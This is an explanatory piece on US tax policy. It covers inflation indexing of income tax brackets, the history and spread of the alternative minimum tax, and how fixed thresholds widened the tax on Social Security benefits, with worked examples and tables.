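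Opponents of indexing feared that it would reduce revenue and give Congress less flexibility over the budget. To shrink the deficit, Congress would have to raise taxes or cut programmes instead of just putting off a tax cut, and existing law already committed about three-quarters of federal spending in the short term. Opponents also thought that regular tax cuts gave Congress a convenient occasion to reform the tax code. But Congress had carried out large reforms in 1954 and 1964, when inflation was low, and several countries with indexed taxes kept changing them.

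The income tax was also supposed to slow inflation automatically. If prices rise because people are spending too much, a tax that takes a growing share of their income should reduce their spending. Simulations for CBO suggested that this effect was weak, since indexing would add only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to the rise in consumer prices over three years. The tax could also restrain spending at the wrong time. When higher oil prices cause inflation, households already have less to spend on everything else, and a higher tax deepens the slump. The simulations left out any psychological effect of indexing on wages and prices, so they do not settle the matter, but they give little reason to keep an unindexed tax for the sake of stability. The argument about voting is the strongest of the set, and it does not depend on an economic forecast.

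In the late 1970s, the Treasury took a middle position on indexing. One of its officials testified at the Senate Finance Committee's (1978) hearing on an indexing bill by Senator Bob Dole. According to Sanders and Greene, the administration thought automatic indexing was necessary only if prices rose fast enough.

A rule of that kind can fail if it ignores small price increases instead of adding them up. If the law had adjusted thresholds only for years in which inflation exceeded 6 percent, the thresholds would have risen by about 64 percent from 1968 to 1979, while prices rose by about 118 percent. If it had instead waited until prices had risen 6 percent since the last adjustment and then made up the whole difference, the thresholds would have kept up. The FDIC's 8 percent rule for its bank thresholds works in this second, safer way.

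### The 1981 Act

Indexing became law as a small part of President Reagan's tax cuts. The Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981* (1981) lists it as a separate amendment that the committee would offer to its own bill. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981* (1981), the final law cut tax rates by 23 percent in stages up to 1984 and lowered the top rate from 70 to 50 percent. Starting in 1985, it also tied the brackets, the zero bracket amount and the personal exemption to consumer prices.

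Esenwein (1994), of the Congressional Research Service, writes that Congress hardly debated indexing because the rate cuts took nearly all the attention. The official explanation referred to "inequitable, unlegislated tax increases and induced spending". Indexing had support on the left as well as the right. Tatom notes that the Black Caucus in the House was the first to call for including it in the Act, when people widely understood that bracket creep raised low-income families' taxes by the largest percentage.

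Indexing did not start until 1985, which left four more years of bracket creep. Tatom's family on half the median income paid 4.3 percent of its income in 1980 and 5.4 percent in 1984, even though its real income was the same and Congress had cut its tax rates. The median family's average rate fell only from 11.9 to 11.3 percent. Inflation was lower than Congress had expected, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Distributional Implications of Repeal or Delay of Income Tax Indexation* (1983) reports that bracket creep was by then forecast to cancel $49 billion of the rate cuts, down from $108 billion.

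Some people argued for delaying indexing because the tax cuts had become more generous than planned. They also cited deficits. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that repealing indexing would raise $6 billion in fiscal 1985 and $40 billion in fiscal 1988. The gain would grow so quickly because each year's missed adjustment would add to the earlier ones. Congress kept indexing despite these arguments.

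### How the adjustment works

A statute that indexes an amount has to name a base year, a price measure and a rounding rule. For any tax year:

adjusted amount = base amount × (price index for a recent 12-month period / price index for the base period), then rounded

The adjustment for 1985 was based on the 4.1 percent rise in average consumer prices from the year ending September 1983 to the year ending September 1984. It raised the zero bracket amount from $3,400 to $3,539, rounded to $3,540, and the exemption from $1,000 to $1,041, rounded to $1,040.

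A 1986 law changed how most amounts were rounded, taking them down to the nearest $50. Esenwein's example is the 1994 standard deduction for couples. Its base amount was $5,000, and prices had risen by a factor of 1.2785, which gives $6,392, or $6,350 after rounding. Taxpayers lose up to $50 of the allowance in a year, but the losses do not build up, because each new calculation starts from the unrounded base amount.

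The price data are always a little out of date because the tax authority needs time to prepare forms. If inflation speeds up, some bracket creep returns for a while, and if it slows down, taxpayers get a small real tax cut. The effect can be noticeable after a sharp change. Tatom calculated that if the 1981 formula had been in effect in the early 1980s, it would have adjusted the 1984 brackets for the very high inflation of 1980 and lowered the median family's average rate to 10.8 percent.

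Congress can also suspend the adjustment. When it created two new top brackets in 1993, it delayed indexing them for a year, so their thresholds were the same in 1993 and 1994.

### The change to chained prices

The law used the standard consumer price index for more than thirty years, until Congress switched to the chained version in 2017. To see how the two differ, suppose a household spends $50 on beef and $50 on chicken, and the price of beef then rises by 20 percent. An index that keeps the original basket rises by 10 percent. If the household responds by cutting beef to 40 percent of its spending, a chained index uses the average of the old and new shares and rises by about 8.5 percent.

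The gap between the two indexes is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, but it compounds. Over the seventeen years to December 2016, a threshold that started at $100,000 would have ended $6,200 lower on the chained index than on the standard one. A worker whose pay follows the standard index will now move slowly up through the brackets. Whether this is a real tax increase depends on which index better measures the cost of living. If the chained index does, the worker is also getting a small real pay rise each year.

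Doubts about the standard index go back to at least 1980, when Sanders and Greene warned that it adjusted too rarely for changes in what people bought and probably overstated the effect of higher energy prices. A later commission under the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index overstated rises in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Institute for Policy Innovation, a think tank, cites a CBO estimate that taking one point off the index would save the government $652.8 billion over ten years, through smaller benefit increases and higher taxes. That much money probably influenced how most people in Washington judged the index.

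Indexing to the chained CPI still raises thresholds substantially when inflation is high. The National Taxpayers Union's *Historical Income Tax Rates & Brackets* shows that the 37 percent rate began at $600,000 for couples in 2018 and at $751,600 in 2025.

### Amounts left off the list

The 1981 Act indexed three features of a tax code that had dozens of fixed amounts, and it set new ones without indexing them. Parents could claim a tax credit on up to $2,400 of childcare costs for one child, workers could deduct up to $2,000 a year for an individual retirement account, and people aged 55 or over could exclude up to $125,000 of profit on the sale of their home. Tatom points out that once the cost of childcare passes the limit, further inflation reduces the credit's value relative to the family's income.

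Sanders and Greene noted two reasons to leave some of these amounts unindexed. Legislators who disliked a particular tax break might prefer to let inflation reduce its value, and indexing every amount would mean more work for the tax authority and more mistakes by taxpayers. Congress later extended indexing to the earned income credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and to the standard deduction that replaced the zero bracket amount, but not to the minimum tax.

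## The alternative minimum tax

In January 1969 the outgoing Treasury Secretary, Joseph Barr, told a committee of Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. Accounting Today's *'Stealth' tax is back* reports that he warned of "a taxpayer revolt" among middle-class households, which had no loopholes to use. Members of Congress received more letters about the 155 that year than about the Vietnam War, and by the end of the year they had passed a minimum tax for people with large tax breaks. About 5.2 million taxpayers paid its successor, the alternative minimum tax (AMT), in 2017.

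About 20,000 people paid the tax in 1970, its first year. Yet people often describe it as a tax on 155 people that grew to cover millions. *The AMT*, by Burman, Gale and Harris, for instance, describes a tax designed to target 155 taxpayers. That figure comes from the scandal that led to the law. Counting from 155 makes the later growth look more than a hundred times larger than it was.

Sources also disagree about the year in which the 155 paid nothing. The Tax Policy Center, a research group run by the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, gives 1966. *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2001), a study by the Joint Economic Committee, which had heard Barr's testimony, gives 1967. Its table for that year shows 15,669 returns with incomes above $200,000, of which 155 showed no tax, so about 99 percent of people with incomes that high paid some tax.

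### From an add-on to an alternative

The 1969 law created an add-on minimum tax, which people paid on top of their regular income tax. The tax was 10 percent of a person's tax preferences above $30,000. Tax preferences were income that the regular tax left out or taxed lightly. The Congressional Research Service counts eight preferences in the original law. The most important was the part of capital gains (profits on the sale of assets such as shares) that the regular tax excluded.

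The tax stayed tiny for six years. In 1975 it had only about 20,000 payers and raised $144 million, about a thousandth of all income tax revenue. Then a Treasury study found that 244 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no income tax in 1974, despite the minimum tax. In 1976 Congress raised the rate to 15 percent and broadened the base, and the number of payers jumped to 250,000 that year. This twelvefold rise, the steepest in the tax's history, came from the amendment rather than from incomes drifting past a fixed threshold.

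By 1978 Congress worried that the add-on tax was discouraging investment. It took capital gains out of that tax and created a second minimum tax for them, the AMT, with its own rates and a $20,000 exemption. People paid the AMT only if it came to more than their other income taxes combined. In 1982 Congress repealed the add-on tax and widened the AMT to replace it, with a flat rate of 20 percent and exemptions of $30,000 for single people and $40,000 for couples. In its report, the Senate committee said the aim was that "no taxpayer with substantial economic income should be able to avoid all tax liability".

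Congress had voted only a year earlier to index the regular tax brackets from 1985. It left the AMT out of that law and set the new exemptions at fixed dollar amounts. It did not index the AMT in 1986 either, when it raised the rate to 21 percent and began withdrawing the exemption from high earners, or in 1993, when it set rates of 26 and 28 percent and an exemption of $45,000 for couples. Neglect plausibly explains these omissions. Fewer than half a million people paid the AMT in most of those years, and hardly any of them had ordinary incomes.

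### How the calculation works

A taxpayer works out the AMT alongside the regular tax, using a wider definition of income, a large exemption and fewer rates:

AMT base = regular taxable income + preferences

tentative minimum tax = 26% × (AMT base − AMT exemption)

AMT = tentative minimum tax − regular tax, or zero if the result is negative

Under the 1993 law, the AMT rate rose to 28 percent on income above $175,000 after the exemption. Couples also lost 25 cents of the exemption for each dollar of AMT base above $150,000. In that range, an extra dollar of income added $1.25 to the amount subject to the AMT, so the 28 percent rate was effectively 35 percent.

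In practice, people pay the larger of the two taxes. Strictly speaking, the AMT is only the excess over the regular tax, so it is an add-on despite its name, as Utah State University Extension points out.

*The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (Lim and Rohaly 2009), a study for the Tax Policy Center, divides preferences into two kinds. Some, such as faster write-offs for business equipment, only change when tax is due. These mostly affect high earners, who can later claim back the AMT they paid on them. Others are permanent, and the biggest in the 2000s were the deduction for state and local taxes and the personal exemptions for each family member, which few people would call tax shelters.

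A hypothetical family shows how the AMT could come to apply without any change in real income. In 1993, a couple with three children in a high-tax state earn $90,000 and pay $10,000 in state and local taxes and $8,000 in mortgage interest. They can deduct both payments under the regular tax, but only the interest under the AMT. The personal exemption is $2,350 for each family member. The regular tax takes 15 percent of the first $36,900 of taxable income, 28 percent of the amount between that and $89,150, and 31 percent of the next bracket.

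Prices then rise by 50 percent, roughly as they did between 1993 and 2010. The family's income, its deductions and the indexed parts of the regular tax rise by the same percentage. The last column uses the regular tax rates for couples in 2010, after the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003: 10 percent up to $16,750, 15 percent up to $68,000 and 25 percent on the next slice. The example leaves out tax credits.

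| | 1993 | Prices up 50%, no tax cuts | Prices up 50%, with tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $90,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Regular taxable income | $60,250 | $90,375 | $90,375 |
| Regular tax | $12,073 | $18,110 | $14,956 |
| AMT base | $82,000 | $123,000 | $123,000 |
| AMT exemption | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Tentative minimum tax | $9,620 | $20,280 | $20,280 |
| AMT owed | none | $2,170 | $5,324 |
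| Total tax | $12,073 | $20,280 | $20,280 |

In 1993 the family's tentative minimum tax is well below its regular tax, so it owes no AMT. After the price rise it owes $2,170 in AMT, and its total tax is 12 percent higher in real terms. The tax cuts then reduce its regular tax by $3,154 but raise its AMT by the same amount, so its total tax doesn't change.

If the AMT exemption had risen with prices, to $67,500, the family would not have owed the AMT even after the tax cuts. The family also would not have owed it if the AMT had allowed the same deductions as the regular tax.

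If the regular tax had also been left unindexed, with its brackets and personal exemptions at their 1993 amounts, the family would owe $22,366 in regular tax and no AMT. Indexing the regular tax saved them about $2,100 but also put them on the AMT. Someone pays the AMT only when it exceeds the regular tax, so whether they pay it depends on how the two taxes grow relative to each other. Inflation pushed both up while both had fixed amounts, but once Congress had indexed the regular tax, every year of inflation narrowed the gap between them.

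The AMT could reach families like this well before 2010. The Joint Economic Committee repeats a GAO example for tax year 2000, in which a couple with six children earned $80,000, rented their home and took the standard deduction. They owed $5,377 in regular tax after credits, and the AMT added $723, or 13 percent, essentially because of the size of their family.

### Three causes, and who paid

Forecasters could see the problem before the tax cuts of 2001. GAO's *Alternative Minimum Tax* (2000) reported a Treasury projection that the number of payers would rise from 1.3 million in 2000 to about 17 million in 2010. Treasury attributed about $24 billion of the AMT's projected 2010 revenue to the lack of indexing and about $7 billion to limits on personal tax credits, such as the child credit. Those limits were due to return when a temporary law expired. The Joint Economic Committee projected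 total AMT revenue of about $38 billion for that year, so the lack of indexing accounted for most of it.

The tax cuts that began in 2001 lowered the regular tax but made no lasting change to the AMT, which narrowed the gap between the two. Lim and Rohaly used the Tax Policy Center's computer model of the tax system to estimate the effects of different laws in 2010.

| Law in 2010 | AMT payers | AMT revenue |
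|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts, no new relief from the AMT | 27.4 million | $102.2 billion |
| No tax cuts since 2001, no new relief | 14.8 million | $38.5 billion |
| Tax cuts, with a higher exemption indexed from then on | 4.4 million | $40.1 billion |

Without the tax cuts, there would have been 12.6 million fewer payers, and with the higher exemption, 23 million fewer. These reductions add up to more than the 27.4 million payers in the first row because millions of people would have owed AMT only through the combination of the tax cuts and the low exemption. The total therefore can't be split into a share for inflation and a share for the cuts. Still, drift alone would have created a mass tax. The second row shows 14.8 million payers without the tax cuts, which Lim and Rohaly attribute mainly to the lack of indexing.

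The deductions that the AMT disallowed had not grown much, and they explain who paid the tax better than how many did. State and local taxes made up about two-thirds of the permanent preferences. Under the unamended law, 42 percent of filers with three or more children would have paid the AMT in 2010, compared with 13 percent of those with none. The share would have been 24 percent in high-tax states and 17 percent in low-tax ones. Among married couples with at least two children and incomes between $75,000 and $100,000, the share would have risen from 0.1 percent in 2009 to 59 percent in 2010.

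The new payers at those incomes would hardly have been avoiding tax. Lim and Rohaly expected AMT payers with incomes between $75,000 and $100,000 to have average preferences of about $19,000 in 2010. A family of four could claim more than that, $25,700, under the regular tax from the standard deduction and personal exemptions alone.

Many people with very high incomes did not pay the AMT. In 2009 about 40 percent of people with incomes above $1 million paid it, compared with 63 percent of those between $500,000 and $1 million. The top regular rate was 35 percent and the top AMT rate was 28 percent, so a very high earner with few deductions owed more under the regular tax. Capital gains also stopped counting as a preference after 1986. When Congress later restored a lower regular tax rate for gains, the AMT generally used the same rate. The AMT had at first applied mainly to untaxed capital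 gains, but it came to fall largely on people who deducted state taxes or had children.

### Counting the payers

The number of payers moved both ways, and Congress caused most of the sudden changes.

| Year | Payers | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20,000 | Add-on tax begins |
| 1976 | 250,000 | Higher rate and wider base |
| 1986 | 610,000 | |
| 1987 | 140,000 | Tax reform of 1986 takes effect |
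| 2000 | 1.6 million | |
| 2009 | 4.0 million | Temporary increase in the exemption |
| 2012 | 4.5 million | Last temporary increase |
| 2013 | 4.0 million | Permanent indexing begins |
| 2017 | 5.2 million | |
| 2018 | 200,000 | Higher exemption and fewer preferences |
| 2023 | 200,000 | |

These figures come from the Tax Policy Center, and those for 2009, 2018 and 2023 are model estimates rather than counts of returns. The figures include people who paid more only because the AMT limited their tax credits. The Joint Economic Committee's numbers for the same years are lower, probably because the committee counts fewer of the people who lost credits. For 1990, it reports 132,000 payers, compared with the Tax Policy Center's 200,000.

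The years between 1987 and 2000 look most like drift. The number of payers rose more than elevenfold while prices rose by about half. Inflation was not the only cause, because Congress raised the AMT's rate twice in that period and real incomes grew. Congress also raised the exemption once, which held the number of payers down.

Later projections were much higher than the numbers that followed. Burman and colleagues expected 36 million payers by 2010. *The Individual AMT* (Harris, Rohaly and colleagues, 2002) put the figure at a third of all taxpayers and warned that the AMT was about to turn from a "class tax" into a "mass tax". It forecast that the AMT would cover 95 percent of taxpayers with incomes between $100,000 and $500,000. These projections assumed that Congress would leave the law alone. Congress changed it, and between 4 and 5 million taxpayers paid the AMT in the years around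 2010.

A larger group had to do the calculation without owing anything. In 1997, 4.4 million people filed the AMT form, but the tax affected only about a fifth of them. The tax authority estimated that the form took more than six hours, and 93 percent of those who filed it paid someone to prepare their return. The Joint Economic Committee valued the time at about $360 million, or 9 percent of what the AMT raised, compared with 1.6 percent for the income tax as a whole. The committee admits that its estimate is rough, but any such measure will be high for a tax when most of the people who fill out the form don't owe it.

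### Patches and the revenue trap

Between 2001 and 2010 Congress passed eight laws, known as patches, that raised the AMT exemption for a year or two at a time. The patch for 2009 set the exemption for couples at $70,950, slightly more than the 1993 amount adjusted for inflation. When a patch expired, the exemption went back to $45,000. Congress often acted at the last moment, and once it acted after the year had ended, when the Senate passed the bill setting the 2012 exemption on 1 January 2013.

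A permanent fix looked unaffordable because Congress's estimators measure a bill's cost against the revenue expected under existing law. Existing law let every patch expire, so their forecasts included large amounts of AMT revenue that hardly anyone in Congress intended to collect. Lim and Rohaly estimated that a higher exemption would reduce AMT revenue by about $62 billion in 2010. Estimators counted only one year of that cost for a patch but every year of it for a permanent fix, and the yearly cost grew as inflation moved more families onto the AMT.

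Harris and colleagues showed the size of the problem by calculating that, by 2008, repealing the regular income tax would cost the government less than repealing the AMT. This is possible because people pay the larger of the two taxes. If Congress repealed the regular tax, everyone would owe the tentative minimum tax, and if it repealed the AMT, everyone would owe the regular tax. Repealing the regular tax therefore costs less once the total tentative minimum tax for all taxpayers exceeds their total regular tax.

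The unindexed AMT also made the tax cuts look cheaper. Lim and Rohaly estimated that without a new patch, the AMT would take back a quarter of the cuts in 2010, and 63 percent of them for households with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000. The official cost of the cuts excluded that money, so Congress could pass larger cuts at the same official cost. Each patch then let taxpayers keep much of it.

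The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the tax authority, described the result in 2012 as "a legislative Rube Goldberg contraption". One law granted popular tax breaks, a second took them away and a third gave them back for a year. The Advocate also complained that repeal looked too expensive only because the estimates were based on a hidden tax increase that voters would not have accepted.

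Hemel's defence of unindexed taxes, that they raise money the government can use, does not work well here because the government never collected most of this revenue. It existed only in forecasts, where it made correcting the exemption properly look reckless. Neglect is also a poor explanation for the years after 2000. Treasury had already forecast 17 million AMT payers when Congress passed the 2001 tax cuts with only temporary relief from the AMT. Perhaps few legislators wanted the AMT to reach that many people, but many needed its revenue in the forecast.

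### Indexing, retreat and partial return

The American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 ended the patches. It set the 2012 exemption at $78,750 for couples and $50,600 for single people, and tied the main AMT amounts to inflation from 2013. It also permanently let people use their personal tax credits against the AMT. The official estimate put the cost of permanent indexing at $1.816 trillion over ten years. The number of AMT payers fell by only half a million, which suggests that little of that cost was a loss compared with continuing the patches.

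The number of AMT payers kept rising after the exemption was indexed, from 4.0 million in 2013 to 5.2 million in 2017, an increase of about 30 percent in four years of modest inflation. The exemption now kept pace with prices, but incomes grew faster, so more people owed the tax. State taxes that rose with incomes would also have added payers. The payers were still mostly upper middle class. In 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service, nearly 97 percent of them had incomes between $75,000 and $1 million.

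The 2017 tax law reduced the number of AMT payers by about 96 percent in a single year. It raised the exemption, which for couples went from $84,500 in 2017 to $126,500 in 2023. It also raised the income at which couples start to lose the exemption, which went from $160,900 to $1,156,300 over the same period. And it cut back the largest preferences in the regular tax by abolishing personal exemptions and limiting the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000. Because these cuts made the regular tax more like the AMT for some people, a family that left the AMT in 2018 did not necessarily get its old tax breaks back.

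Even then, about 6 million households a year filed the AMT form between 2018 and 2022, according to figures cited by Accounting Today from the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours simpler taxes. Only 150,000 to 250,000 of them owed the tax. Before the 2017 law, 10.8 million had filed the form.

Congress made the 2017 rules temporary, which brought the revenue trap back on a smaller scale. The Tax Policy Center projected that if the rules expired, 7.6 million taxpayers would owe the AMT in 2026. Its *How much revenue does the AMT raise?* (2024) projected that revenue would then jump from $6.6 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2026.

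The 2025 tax law made the higher exemptions permanent but reduces them at lower incomes than before. In 2025 the exemption began to shrink at $626,350 for single people and $1,252,700 for couples. From 2026 those thresholds are $500,000 and $1 million, and the exemption shrinks by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income instead of 25. The exemption for couples in 2026 is $140,200, according to TaxSlayer's *What is Alternative Minimum Tax Form 6251*, so it reaches zero at $1,280,400.

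In 2025, a couple with an AMT base of $1.2 million kept the whole exemption of $137,000. In 2026, the same couple keeps only $40,200 of a $140,200 exemption, which adds about $27,000 to their tentative minimum tax. For couples in this range who pay the AMT, an extra dollar of income can be taxed at an effective rate of 42 percent, because it adds $1.50 to the amount taxed at 28 percent.

Legislators deliberately lowered these thresholds to reach people with high incomes, and inflation will not extend their reach. The thresholds for 2027 are already higher, at $515,950 and $1,031,900, according to the tax site ustax.tools, which cites the tax authority's official figures. But the new law also raised the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes, so some people now have a larger deduction that the AMT disallows.

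Nobody has published a firm count of AMT payers for 2026. According to Financial Planning's *5 key questions to calculate the new alternative minimum tax*, the 2025 law will increase the number of households subject to the AMT, but liability will not return to its level before the 2017 law. A wealth adviser quoted by Accounting Today made the much looser prediction that several million more people would pay the AMT or at least have to estimate it. The revenue estimates point to a noticeable increase. York's *Eliminate the Individual Alternative Minimum Tax*, an option in the Tax Foundation's list of reforms, puts the cost of repeal at $271.1 billion over ten years, or about $27 billion a year. That is four times the Tax Policy Center's projection for 2025, although the two groups use different models.

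### The case for a minimum tax

Barr originally argued that most households paid tax at the full rate because they had no way to avoid it, and that they would stop accepting the system if they saw rich people pay nothing. He also told Congress that special tax breaks were very difficult to end. Each tax break has its defenders, and some serve a good purpose, but a minimum tax lets a legislature keep them all and still limit how far one person can combine them.

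Critics reply that the AMT has achieved very little. The Joint Economic Committee calculated that in 1998, 2,105 people with incomes above $200,000, about one in a thousand at that level, paid income tax only because of the AMT. Another 1,467 still paid nothing. The committee's chairman was a Republican who disliked the tax, but opposition went well beyond his party. The Taxpayer Advocate, the tax section of the American Bar Association, the accountants' professional body and the staff of Congress's tax committee all recommended repeal.

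However, the committee's figure is a weak test of the AMT's value because it counts only people who would otherwise have paid no tax. It leaves out anyone whose tax the AMT raised from 2 percent of income to 15 percent. It also leaves out people who never bought a tax shelter because the AMT would have cancelled the benefit, and they can't be identified by simply counting returns.

The $200,000 line used to judge the tax is itself a fixed threshold. People above it filed 15,669 returns in 1967 and more than 2 million in 1998. Adjusted for inflation since 1976, the line would have been about $573,000 in 1998, and 385,000 returns would have been above it. Anyone who still judges the tax by how many people above $200,000 escape it is looking at a much less exclusive group than the one that angered the public in 1969.

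The defenders have a better argument from the years when patches kept the exemption near its old real value. In 2009, households with incomes of $200,000 or more, about 4 percent of the total, paid 94 percent of the AMT and 63 percent of the regular income tax. Without a patch, households below $200,000 would have paid more than 40 percent of the AMT in 2010. So a minimum tax can stay concentrated on high incomes if lawmakers keep raising its exemption with inflation. The damage to ordinary families came from the unindexed amounts and the choice of what to count as preferences, not from the idea of a minimum tax.

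The choice of which tax preferences to disallow is harder to defend. The regular tax gives larger families and people with heavy state taxes a lower bill on the view that they have less left to pay with. The AMT took that relief away but kept the low rate on capital gains. Lim and Rohaly also reject the common claim that the AMT taxed more income at lower rates. In 2009, 56 percent of its payers had less income subject to the AMT than to the regular tax, and 78 percent faced a higher marginal rate. A minimum tax aimed at people like the original 155 would need a high exemption, no penalty for children, and capital gains back in the base.

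## US taxes on Social Security benefits and investment income

Before 1984, nobody paid federal income tax on Social Security benefits, the monthly payments that most retired Americans receive. When Congress began taxing them, it set income thresholds so high that only about one beneficiary in ten owed anything. The thresholds have not changed since, and nearly half of beneficiaries now owe tax. The alternative minimum tax also spread while its amounts stayed the same, at first mostly through neglect, but Congress seems to have known that the tax on Social Security benefits would reach more people and to have wanted that.

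### Why benefits became taxable

The Treasury ruled in 1938 and 1941 that Social Security benefits were tax-free. It probably saw them as a kind of gift, according to the Social Security Administration's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits*, a note by the agency's historian. Retired workers with private pensions, by contrast, paid tax on their whole pension except the part that came from their own contributions, which they had already paid tax on as wages.

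In 1979 an official advisory council called the Treasury's position wrong. It estimated that people then starting work would pay for at most 17 percent of their benefits through their own payroll taxes, so taxing benefits like pensions would make 83 percent of them taxable. The council instead recommended making half of benefits taxable, which it called "rough justice".

Many members of Congress resisted even that, and supporters added thresholds to spare people with low or moderate incomes. The Greenspan Commission (1983), a bipartisan panel that had to find money for Social Security before its retirement fund ran out, recommended income thresholds of $20,000 for single people and $25,000 for couples, not counting benefits. It expected about 10 percent of beneficiaries to pay. It also admitted that, under its plan, half of a person's benefits would become taxable all at once, so someone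 just above the threshold would end up with less money than someone just below it. Congress fixed this by phasing in the tax above the threshold.

### How the tax works for one couple

The test uses a measure called combined income:

combined income = adjusted gross income without benefits + tax-exempt interest + half of Social Security benefits

Adjusted gross income is roughly a person's income before the standard deduction. Under the 1983 law, single people with a combined income above $25,000 and couples with one above $32,000 add some of their benefits to their taxable income. The amount they add is the smaller of half their benefits and half their combined income above the threshold.

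In 1993 Congress added a second tier, at $34,000 for single people and $44,000 for couples. Above it, each extra dollar of combined income makes another 85 cents of benefits taxable, up to 85 percent of all benefits. These percentages determine how much of the benefit is included in taxable income, which is then taxed at the ordinary rates.

A hypothetical couple in 1984 has $15,000 in pension income and $10,000 in Social Security benefits. Prices then triple, roughly as they have since 1984, and the couple's income triples too.

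| | 1984 | Prices tripled, fixed thresholds | Prices tripled, thresholds rising with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | $15,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Benefits | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Combined income | $20,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| First threshold | $32,000 | $32,000 | $96,000 |
| Taxable benefits | none | $19,600 | none |

In the middle column, the couple's combined income is $16,000 above the second threshold. They count 85 percent of that, or $13,600, and add $6,000 for the range between $32,000 and $44,000, where half of each dollar counts. The total of $19,600 is below the cap of $25,500, so about 65 percent of their benefits are taxable. Under the 1983 rules alone, the taxable amount would be $14,000. The 1993 change accounts for less than a third of the $19,600, and the fixed thresholds account for the rest.

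The couple's marginal tax rate is also higher than the rate for their bracket. If they withdraw another $100 from a retirement account, $85 more of their benefits becomes taxable, so their taxable income rises by $185. In the 12 percent bracket, they pay $22.20 in tax on the $100.

### From one in ten to nearly half

The thresholds stay fixed while benefits grow. New retirees' benefits rise with wages, and existing benefits rise with prices each year, so the annual cost-of-living increase pushes people towards the thresholds. *Income Taxes on Social Security Benefits* (Purcell 2015), a study for the Social Security Administration, compiles most of the estimates below. The 1994 figure comes from *Proposals to Modify the Taxation of Social Security Benefits* (Pattison and Harrington), and the 2026 figure comes from *Social Security's Finances* (Dahl 2026), testimony for the Congressional Budget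 Office (CBO).

| Year | Share owing tax on benefits | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | about 8% | families |
| 1994 | about 20% | families |
| 2000 | 32% | beneficiaries |
| 2003 | 39% | beneficiaries |
| 2014 | 49% | beneficiaries |
| 2026 | 48% | beneficiaries |
| 2050 (projection from 2015) | 56% | families |

The share has hardly moved since 2014, although inflation has continued to erode the thresholds. People owe tax on their benefits only if their income passes the threshold and they still have taxable income after deductions. Congress greatly increased the standard deduction in 2017, which probably offset much of the effect of the eroding thresholds.

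The share of benefits subject to tax, which a count of payers does not measure, has also grown. Less than 30 percent of all benefits were taxable in 2014, according to a CBO estimate that Purcell cites. By 2023 the figure was 38.2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefit Taxation Highlights* (2026).

Purcell used a model of tax law as it stood in 2013 that left out children and nursing home residents, who seldom owe the tax. This helps explain why he estimated the share at 56 percent of families as early as 2020, well above CBO's figure for 2026. He also assumed that Congress would index the ordinary tax brackets to wages after 2023. Congress has kept them indexed to prices, which should push the share up in the long run.

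The increase falls mainly on families in the middle of the income range. Families in the second-lowest quarter paid an average of 0.5 percent of their benefits in tax in 2010, and Purcell projected that this would rise to 4.3 percent by 2050, compared with 1.1 percent for the lowest quarter. Even when the benefit thresholds no longer protect them, most of the poorest retirees owe no income tax because their income is below the standard deduction, which Congress indexes.

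### Evidence that Congress planned it

Several official accounts agree that Congress left the thresholds fixed on purpose. The Congressional Research Service says the aim was for all benefits to become taxable eventually, as wages and prices grew. The Social Security Administration's historian calls the thresholds "intentionally not indexed", and Esenwein also calls the lack of indexing deliberate. But these accounts all date from at least ten years after the vote, and Purcell, who agrees with them, relies on a Senate Finance Committee document from 1993.

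The record from 1983 is less explicit. The Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Act Amendments of 1983* (1983) gives two reasons for the tax: fairness between kinds of retirement income and money for the trust funds. Its section on the tax gives no reason for leaving the thresholds unindexed. It also says that only people with "substantial taxable income from other sources" will pay, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eventually tax everyone's benefits.

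The committee's revenue estimates are better evidence. It expected the tax to raise $2.6 billion in 1984 and $6.7 billion in 1989, growth of about 21 percent a year, much faster than retirees' incomes were likely to grow. The tax would provide 16 percent of the bill's money by 1989 but cover nearly 30 percent of the long-range deficit. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the tax's growth, because some of the bill's other measures brought in their money early. Still, members could see from these tables that they were voting for a tax that would get much bigger.

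Lawmakers also knew about indexing, since Congress had voted to index the income tax only two years earlier. Bob Dole, a longtime supporter of indexing, submitted the committee's report. In 1993 Congress reopened the provision, added two thresholds and left all four unindexed, which makes an oversight very unlikely.

The term "drift" still fits because it refers to the effect on coverage, whether or not anyone forgot to update the law. Unlike in many of Hacker's cases, the drafters built in the growth from the start, and it would continue as long as Congress did nothing.

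### The temporary deduction of 2025

The 2025 tax law gives taxpayers aged 65 or over an extra deduction of $6,000 each from 2025 to 2028, according to Open Exam Prep's *9.6 Social Security Taxation*, a study guide. High earners get less or nothing. The deduction affects the tax due only after people have worked out how much of their benefits to include in income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits and the Senior Deduction in P.L. 119-21*. Politicians nonetheless often describe it as relief from the tax on benefits.

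If the couple in the example are both over 65, they still count $19,600 of benefits as income, but they can deduct up to $12,000 more. In the 12 percent bracket, this saves them at most $1,440. Some retirees with less income will owe no tax.

The deduction does not change the thresholds or the 50 and 85 percent rules. People over 65 can claim it even if they receive no Social Security, but people under 65 who receive disability or survivors' benefits cannot. When it expires, many of the people it spared will owe tax on their benefits again, and four more years of inflation will have lowered the real value of the thresholds.

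### The net investment income tax

Congress used fixed thresholds again in 2010, in a tax to help finance that year's health care reform. Since 2013, individuals with incomes above $200,000 and couples with incomes above $250,000 have paid an extra 3.8 percent on investment income such as interest, dividends and capital gains. The tax applies to their investment income or the amount by which their income exceeds the threshold, whichever is smaller. A couple with $240,000 in salaries and $30,000 in dividends are $20,000 over the threshold, so they pay 3.8 percent of $20,000, or $760.

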